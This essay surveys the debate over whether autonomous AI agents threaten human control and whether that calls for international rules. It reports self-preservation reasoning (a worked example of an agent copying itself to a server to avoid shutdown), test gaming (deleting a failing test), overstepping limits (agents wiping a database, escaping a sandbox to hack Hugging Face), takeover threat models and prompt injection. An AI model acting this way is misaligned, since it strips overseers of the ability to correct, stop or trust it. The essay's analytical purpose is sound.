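# Whether autonomous AI is a threat that calls for global coordination

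## What AI autonomy means and what is claimed about it

Autonomous AI is artificial intelligence that carries out tasks with little human supervision. Most of the current debate concerns AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal using software tools such as a web browser or a code runner. Companies already use agents to write programs, search the scientific literature and find security holes. Many scientists, company heads and governments believe that this growing independence could seriously harm human welfare or human government, and some conclude that countries must act together to prevent it. Others think that the warnings exaggerate or misdescribe the danger, or that countries can deal with it without global rules.

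The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry to the early decades of computing, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. The public debate in its present form began on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories wanted the "risk of extinction from AI" treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They wrote in a preamble that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about and that they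 hoped to "open up discussion", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

They succeeded, but the sentence doesn't mention agents, autonomy or loss of control. Someone could have signed it while worrying only about terrorists using AI to design a virus.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers in text and a person decides what to do with the answer, while an agent takes actions itself. The agent is built around a language model, a program that developers train to produce text. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, for example by opening a file or running a test, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the agent reaches its goal, gives up or hands the job back to a person. There may be no person reviewing the commands before the software executes them,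 and then, as Bengio and colleagues point out, people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage.

Autonomy is how much an AI system decides and does without a person approving each step. Engineers were grading machines by their degree of autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a framework for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. The car industry has a similar scale for self-driving. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out three ways to grade an agent: by what it achieves, by the role it plays, or by the role it leaves to the user. Feng and colleagues chose the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), and their version is the easiest to picture.

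Suppose an online shop discovers that its checkout sometimes charges customers twice.

- If the programmer is an operator, she hunts for the fault herself and asks the agent for help with particular steps: explain this function, rewrite that line. The agent does nothing until she asks.
- If she is a collaborator, she and the agent plan the repair together and divide the work, and she can edit what the agent has done or take over at any moment.
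- If she is an approver, the agent finds the fault, writes the repair and tests it alone. It stops for her permission only when it fails or reaches a risky step, such as changing the live payment system.
- If she is an observer, the agent does all of this and installs the repair too. She can watch.

(Between collaborator and approver Feng and colleagues place a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work.)

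The same model could do the job in all of these ways. Autonomy is therefore partly a choice that people make when they set up an agent, and they can choose differently for a payment system than for a holiday rota. The levels can also overstate how much control people have. An approver who clicks "yes" forty times a day without reading exercises no more control than an observer. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent approvals from becoming meaningless as an open problem.

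### Misalignment and loss of control

Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to make all the software's tests pass, and the agent deletes the test that fails. This is a small case of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what the people responsible for it intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment arises. The goal people specify may poorly represent the goal they have in mind, as with the shop's tests. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, so its training didn't distinguish getting the coin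 from going to that spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An agent can do harm without this sort of misalignment. It can malfunction, or someone else can take it over. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents that the agents read. People could also deliberately build or instruct a system to evade control.

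Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The two definitions classify one real case differently, in which a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers the case because nobody had reliably directed the agent, but the stricter definition excludes it because control was easy to regain.

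In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to clear this up by sorting cases into degrees. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on the damage. They ordered the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

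The mildest degree is Deviation, which means some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. Examples include the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control, which they define as starting at about $1.4 billion of damage. They adapted that figure from a US government threshold for events of national importance. When they wrote, in November 2025, no real incident had caused that much damage.

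Bounded loss of control comes just beyond the line. The damage is great, and containing it is hard but possible. In a scenario called CyberChain Reaction, which Stix and colleagues take from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI is difficult to remove and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category.

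Strict loss of control is permanent, and its harm is as severe as possible. The other four scenarios fall into this category, and all end in human extinction.

This vocabulary is useful because it stops people from using one phrase for both a deleted database and human extinction, but it is weak as a measurement. The scenarios come from what researchers have imagined, so the figure of eight out of 12 describes the literature and doesn't show what is likely. Stix and colleagues also used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence, so their chart has no place for a small harm that nobody can stop. They left out human disempowerment, a future in which people survive but no longer decide much, because they found it too uncertain to estimate in economic terms. Yet this is what some of the people most worried about AI fear. Bengio and colleagues describe one route to it,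 passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they lose control without any system having seized it.

### The threat claim and the coordination claim

Most warnings about autonomous AI combine two claims. The threat claim is that growing AI autonomy could gravely harm human welfare or government. The coordination claim is that countries must act together to prevent that harm.

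The claim that AI is a threat is easily confused with the claim that it calls for global coordination. When the 2023 statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned that future AI systems could threaten human existence and added that reducing the risk "will require global action", on the scale of the effort to avoid nuclear war. The statement itself was less definite, because a "global priority" could be a problem that every country works on at home, like heart disease, or one that all countries have to work on jointly.

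The step from calling autonomous AI a threat to calling for global coordination needs its own argument. Earthquakes kill many people, yet a country protects itself mainly through its own building codes, and a treaty with its neighbours would not make its houses any sturdier. A minister could likewise accept that an AI agent might one day shut down her country's hospitals, and respond by keeping agents off hospital networks, making the companies that sell them pay for damage, and keeping backup systems ready. She can accept the threat claim and reject the coordination claim without contradicting herself. To change her mind, someone would have to show that her precautions fail if other countries take none, that an agreement between countries could work, and that it would not do more harm than it prevents.

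Stix and colleagues make part of that argument when they say that Strict loss of control would reach every country even if it started in one, so each country has an interest in what the others build. This reasoning is hard to fault when the outcome is extinction. It doesn't apply to a wiped database, which is a problem for the company that owned it, and it applies to Bounded cases only if the damage crosses borders. People who fear "loss of control" may therefore disagree about treaties because they have different degrees of it in mind.

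Conversely, a government that considers talk of runaway AI nonsense may still want common international standards for agents, because such standards make trade easier.

### What the two official assessments found

Two international scientific bodies have assessed the threat claim at the request of governments, and their headline findings sound as if they conflict.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, grew out of a 2023 meeting of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England. He and an independent writing team decided the content, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report synthesises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The February 2026 edition concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" as loss of control, but are improving in relevant areas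 such as autonomous operation. To cause loss of control, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Laboratories had seen early signs of some of the abilities, but not the sustained, real-world combination of them that loss of control would require. The report describes disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is in future. Some find even extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

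The United Nations panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its 40 members, scientists and other experts from every region, serve in a personal capacity. Bengio also chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is scientific, so members may write about what is relevant to policy but may not prescribe policy, and they may not address military AI. The panel reported that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions, that evidence is accumulating that agents already do so, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

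The two findings can both be true, because the February finding concerns what AI systems could do and the July finding concerns what scientists can promise about them. Similarly, a toddler may be unable to drive the family car even though nothing guarantees that he will do as he is told. The findings are uncomfortable together because the systems' abilities are growing much faster than the grounds for any promise about them.

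It is also easy to infer too much from either finding. The absence of a guarantee shows little, since science offers none for human employees either, and an agent that violates an instruction may have committed nothing worse than a Deviation. The February reassurance is out of date. It rests on evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can manage doubled every four to seven months. Neither assessment covers the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two assessments are also not independent. They share Bengio and at least two other experts, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*.

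Neither body has the authority to tell governments what to do, though both describe an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late. The UN panel wrote only that coordinated international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks", and did not demand a treaty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, is free to go further. In the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, he urged leaders to "act together, and without delay". At the launch, UN News (2026) reported, he warned that governments and the public would lose influence over where AI leads if it kept developing without common rules.

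### Five views

People respond to the two claims in five main ways. Some hold that superhuman AI would probably end human control and that governments should ban it. Others consider the danger uncertain but serious enough to justify common rules now. A third group worries that people could lose control gradually, by handing decisions over to AI until they can no longer take them back. Many researchers reject these three views and regard AI as a powerful technology that people can keep under control. The strongest critics reject the warnings outright, because they think the warnings serve the interests of the people who issue them or because they fear global control of AI more than AI itself.

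## The view that superhuman AI would probably end human control and should be banned

People who hold this view worry less about today's agents than about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Nate Soares, its president, make the case in their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect everyone on Earth to die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon. ControlAI, a campaign group, lobbies politicians for a ban.

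Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence is possible, as Steven Adler points out in his review of their book. But they think people would need many attempts to get it right and would have only one.

Their argument has four premises.

1. Training selects behaviour. It does not install a goal that the developers have chosen.
2. A capable agent with almost any goal gains from staying in operation and acquiring resources.
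3. A system much more capable than people would succeed if it tried to take control from them.
4. People could not correct the first failure.

If all four are true, it hardly matters who builds the system. A careful democracy would lose control in the same way as a reckless dictator, so MIRI rejects the idea that the right people must build it first. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would remove human obstacles without needing to hate anyone, much as Stockfish, the top chess program, captures its opponent's pieces because that makes a win more likely.

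### Does training install the goals that developers choose?

Engineers train a language model by scoring its outputs and using a procedure called gradient descent to nudge its billions of adjustable numbers towards better scores. This keeps whatever internal machinery scores well, but engineers don't write the model's goals into it. MIRI describes such systems as grown rather than designed, and nobody can tell from the numbers what a system will pursue in a new situation. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game ignored the coin once researchers had moved it.

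Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced creatures that like sweet food and sex. People kept using artificial sweeteners and contraception even after they learned what evolution had selected for. *IABIED Book Review* retells a story from the pair's book about an AI version of this. A company trains a chatbot named Mink to delight its users so that they keep paying. Mink becomes very powerful, and strings of gibberish turn out to satisfy its real goal better than delighted users do, much as sucralose satisfies a taste that evolved for fruit. Nothing in training ruled this out, because no user had typed such strings.

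Critics reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that evolution can only alter the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. In their view, training an AI system is more like bringing up a child, and most children grow up with recognisably human values. But the analogy with evolution has some basis. According to the review, developers commonly build a scoring system from people's ratings and then train the model to score well on it. Evolution similarly fixed what animals find rewarding and left each animal to learn from those rewards.

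The critics' best evidence is how well language models already understand what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would give people tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. His test counts against the old fear of a machine that takes its instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that developers can give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing at all, however well they word it. A model can answer ethical questions well without those answers governing what it does.

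But their position also has a weakness. They count a model's bad behaviour as evidence of bad goals, yet say that a model that behaves well may be hiding bad goals until it has the power to act. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu compare this reasoning to theology. They are right that a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour gains little support from either. The theory could still be true, just as someone with a clean record could later embezzle money.

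Developers cannot currently verify what goals an AI system has, and few people on any side dispute that. Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs the further claim that those goals would almost certainly be alien and deadly, which is much weaker because it rests mostly on analogies. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks the worry about alien drives has real force but is less worrying than the book makes it. *IABIED Book Review* describes its reviewer's shift from being fairly sure that the book was right to finding it only somewhat more convincing than its critics.

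### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Suppose a shop gives an agent the single goal of sending out every parcel by Friday. The agent has a 90% chance of succeeding if it runs all week, but there is a 10% chance that the manager will switch it off on Wednesday, in which case it will fail. If the agent does the work without trying to prevent the shutdown, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

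The agent could instead spend Monday copying itself to a rented server that the manager can't reach. Losing a day cuts its chance of finishing to 88%, but the off switch can no longer stop it. An agent that picks the plan most likely to succeed will copy itself to the server.

The agent's goal did not include survival. The comparison would have come out the same way if the shop had asked for proofs of theorems or a thousand new trees, because an agent that is switched off can't produce either. A bigger budget or a stolen password could also raise the chance of success for most goals. MIRI adds that a change of goal is an obstacle too, because if the manager retrains the agent to tidy the warehouse, the parcels don't go out.

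By the same arithmetic, the agent would leave the switch alone if its goal also counted evading the manager as a loss of ten percentage points. The server plan would then score 78, below the alternative's 81.

Thorstad makes roughly this objection to the premise. He writes that money would help him with nearly everything he cares about, but he still wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The fact that power is useful for most goals doesn't show that most agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires.

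However, a scruple can be too weak to stop an agent from escaping its manager. If escaping would raise the agent's chance of success from 20% to 95%, a ten-point penalty won't prevent it, and a more capable agent will find more opportunities of that size. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment rapid swamping. Milder misalignment, such as slightly overvaluing situations in which people drink green tea, doesn't call for a treaty. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect developers to build and release a system with rapid swamping, and the answer depends on how well training works.

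### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace examples like the parcels with proofs. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and future rewards count for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power that an agent has in state *s* like this:

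Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. V\* is the total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent collects from *s* onwards if it follows the best possible plan, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to do well from *s* across the goals it might have.

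A simple case illustrates the proof. An agent can enter an "off" state, which it can never leave, or it can enter a room and settle in one of two states, A or B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to off, A and B in six ways. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so under most of the possible goals the agent does best by entering the room. With three states in the room, the proportion rises from two-thirds to three-quarters.

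Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one choice leads to everything another does and more (give or take a relabelling of the states), then at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards favour the choice with more options. An agent that has been switched off has only one option, so agents with most goals do better by staying on. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the share to at least three-quarters for a small environment of this kind, and it could be far higher in a richer one. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

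Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that we can learn little from it about real AI systems. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without much argument, that agents would also seize resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large sealed network of harmless states. Dreamland has more states than the rooms, so by the same theorem most goals now favour going there and never leaving. If that prediction is sound, the danger is easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead treat Dreamland as another way of being shut down, then counting states was never a good way to predict what agents do.

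Thorstad's deepest objection is that a real agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but if those two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of things he might do, most rearrangements of his values make him a criminal, yet he is no more likely to commit a crime than before. Four of the six goals in the example of the room favour staying on, but developers don't choose goals at random.

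J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental divergence*. He finds that some aims are convergent and that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. As Thorstad reports, Gallow doubts that this tendency would lead them to disempower people, since an agent that did so would have fewer others to interact with and might lose options. Gallow also warns against defining power as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. That definition makes it trivially true that everyone benefits from power.

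The fullest reply is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He then considers an agent with random goals, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it favours. If one situation offers all the possibilities of another and more, this agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

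Tarsney then shows that the thesis predicts little in ordinary life, where most choices create some options and remove others. An agent content with nearly any outcome gains most from the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes nearly every outcome gains most from the power to bring about the few good ones. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. The exception is absolute or near-absolute power, which is better than almost any alternative for almost any goal. So the thesis predicts a good deal about an AI with a real chance of near-total control, but rather little about one with many rivals.

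That rescues part of the premise, in just the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It doesn't show that real systems will have random goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does. The dispute about the theorems therefore depends on training. Turner's counting is ominous if training leaves a system's goals more or less arbitrary, but irrelevant if training reliably steers them. *IABIED Book Review* describes a precedent that should make people wary of counting. Almost all the curves that pass exactly through a set of data points are useless for predicting the next point, and many theorists wrongly concluded from this that very large neural networks would only memorise their data.

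### Would it win, and would people get a second try?

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people, so that every week they do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. It compares humans at war with them to an 11th-century army fighting a modern one. MIRI admits that experiments take time however fast you think, but it expects the AI to get around this by planning each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and by working with tiny machines or microbes, which allow quick trials.

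The chess comparison makes a takeover look too easy, because chess players start with the same pieces, while a real system would start with whatever access people had given it. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether such a takeover would succeed among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step from a bad goal to extinction must be justified separately. People live across the planet in very different conditions, and some might adapt even after a global disaster. This objection works better against extinction than against loss of control, which requires far less. Anyone who grants that a system surpasses all of humanity at science, strategy and persuasion has also already granted most of the premise. The better question is whether such a system would arrive suddenly, perhaps because AI had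 begun to improve itself, or after years of weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the change has to be sudden in one respect. While an AI is too weak to take over, tests can't show what it would do if it could, and once it is strong enough, a mistake is final. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test only on the ground and can't fetch back. MIRI compares it to choosing a ruler, where you learn nothing about how candidates would use real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

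A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, replied to *The Problem* by asking what would change if people had three years to work with AI of roughly human ability before clearly superhuman AI appeared. The commenter guessed that a takeover would then be about a third as likely. During such a period, an AI that couldn't beat everyone else would often do better by cooperating. Failures would also be small enough for people to survive, like the Bounded cases of Stix and colleagues, and engineers could study them. MIRI answers that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous is intelligent enough to wait. That is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but a less convincing reason to expect no visible failures, since all the weaker systems would also have to judge correctly when to wait.

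### Why a ban and not regulation

Governments usually license dangerous products. The maker of an aircraft or a drug shows that it passes certain tests, and inspectors check. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) concede that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They regard superintelligence as an exception because nobody knows how to align it, so a licensing office would have no test to apply. Nobody can predict how large a training run must be before a dangerous ability appears, either, so a rule that takes effect only after signs of danger may come too late. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs a copy as well as everyone who trains a new one.

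Some AI companies hope that a short delay would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares object that people couldn't tell which of the AIs' proposed solutions were right.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a government doesn't have to believe MIRI's 90% to support a ban. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and no safety authority would accept that risk from a nuclear power station. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't quite justify a ban. The 10% is a summary of opinions, and a minister who accepts it might think strict regulation would reduce the risk to 1% with fewer drawbacks. By Scher and colleagues' own account, the ban would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors,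 and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. A 10% risk justifies all this only if milder rules would leave most of the danger in place.

The ban would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. On this view, the need for global coordination follows almost directly from the threat, because a country that keeps AI agents out of its own hospitals is still exposed to a superintelligence built abroad.

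Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. People could sign it without accepting MIRI's argument, for instance because they think the public should have a say before companies build superintelligence. The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists or how to enforce the ban.

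### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published a detailed answer to the question of enforcement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and sit on its Executive Council, which decides by unanimity. The draft limits the amount of computation that goes into training a model, measured in single arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model freely.
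- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training and can pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Under these limits, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another model with as much computation as GPT-4.

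Inspectors can count chips more easily than computing operations. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move their chips into a monitored facility. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. MIRI thinks this is feasible because few companies are involved in making AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

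The draft also prohibits some research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They make an exception because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold every year. After four years at that rate, a job that now takes 16 H100s would need only a fifth of one, and MIRI estimates that one H100 equals three to ten home computers. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's laptops.

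A country that suspects another of cheating could demand an answer within five days and request an inspection at short notice. If the council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. The council needs unanimity, however, so either superpower could presumably block a ruling against itself. The draft also lets members act against any country or group, whether or not it belongs to the agreement, on credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence. They would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities, but they would have to explain their actions publicly and stop once the work stopped.

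An attack on another country's data centre could start a war. MIRI replies that governments which understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them other options to try first. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The full ban could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

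### The premise on which the ban depends most

*IABIED Book Review* treats the difficulty of alignment as the central issue, and the case for alarm depends on it. If developers could reliably give a superintelligence good goals, it would do no harm by staying in operation. But the case for a ban depends most on the premise that people could not correct the first failure.

The case for a ban largely depends on whether an AI that took control could keep it. If the first systems to try were too weak to keep it, people could shut them down, find out what went wrong and tighten the rules, as they have done after plane crashes. That would be an argument for strict regulation, even if nearly all the systems had bad goals. Regulation based on learning from accidents would not work if people could never regain control after the first one. A ban then looks much more reasonable, even if the chance of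 bad goals is only 10%.

The premise is also hard to test in advance. MIRI itself observes that the first AI systems to attempt deception are bad at it, and complains that people therefore conclude the behaviour is harmless. If early systems are clumsy, there will be warnings, so the premise depends partly on a prediction that people will ignore them or fail to find a remedy in time.

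## The view that the danger is uncertain but serious enough for common rules now

MIRI's case for a ban depends on a prediction about what superhuman AI would do. Other people want international rules without making that prediction. Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and OpenAI's head Sam Altman all warn that people could lose control of AI, as do the more than 1,000 AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

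People who hold this view argue that no developer can show its most capable systems will stay under control, that a developer who slows down alone falls behind, and that a failure in one country can hurt people in others. If so, every country gains from limits that bind all of them.

The claim about control is the least disputed. The UN's scientific panel had already reported that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio complained that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. You can accept the claim about control without believing that AI systems have bad goals. Similarly, an airline can't carry passengers in an untested aircraft, even if nobody has shown that it will crash.

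Rapid AI development makes the problem worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If a safety team needs three months to examine a model and a better one arrives every six weeks, the team falls further behind with each new model.

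There is some evidence that failures cross borders. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website in June and opened files that weren't public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The harm was small, probably no more than a Deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Unlike the Australian case, his figure is a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

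These claims alone don't justify common rules. Countries gain from shared limits only if they can check that others follow them, and a government that expects to win the AI race may prefer to accept the risk.

### What the employees' letter asks for

The letter appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to improve their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

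The signers' only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances. They say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

The letter's signatories don't ask anyone to slow down AI development yet. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in a supportive blog post, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that this helped the letter attract so many people. Someone can want a way to slow down development without thinking it should be used now.

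By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By contrast, nobody in Meta's leadership signed the 2023 statement on extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

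The signers disagree about a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also quotes two signers who have doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but not that they want to use it.

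The letter doesn't describe the tools. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offers one idea of how they might work. Officials would decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing research this way would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to prepare, partly by speeding up work on verification, because without preparation such pacing would be impossible when the need arose.

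### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed and argued that companies should slow down now. His reasons were recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks every leading company should treat as if it had happened to them. Under his proposal, training would continue and progress would "still seem fast", but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

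His plan has three parts, which different people would have to carry out:

- Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
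- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and would take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

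Only the last part is global, and it is the most tentative. A reader could accept the other two and reject the coordination claim. Amodei also attaches the condition that a slowdown should not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

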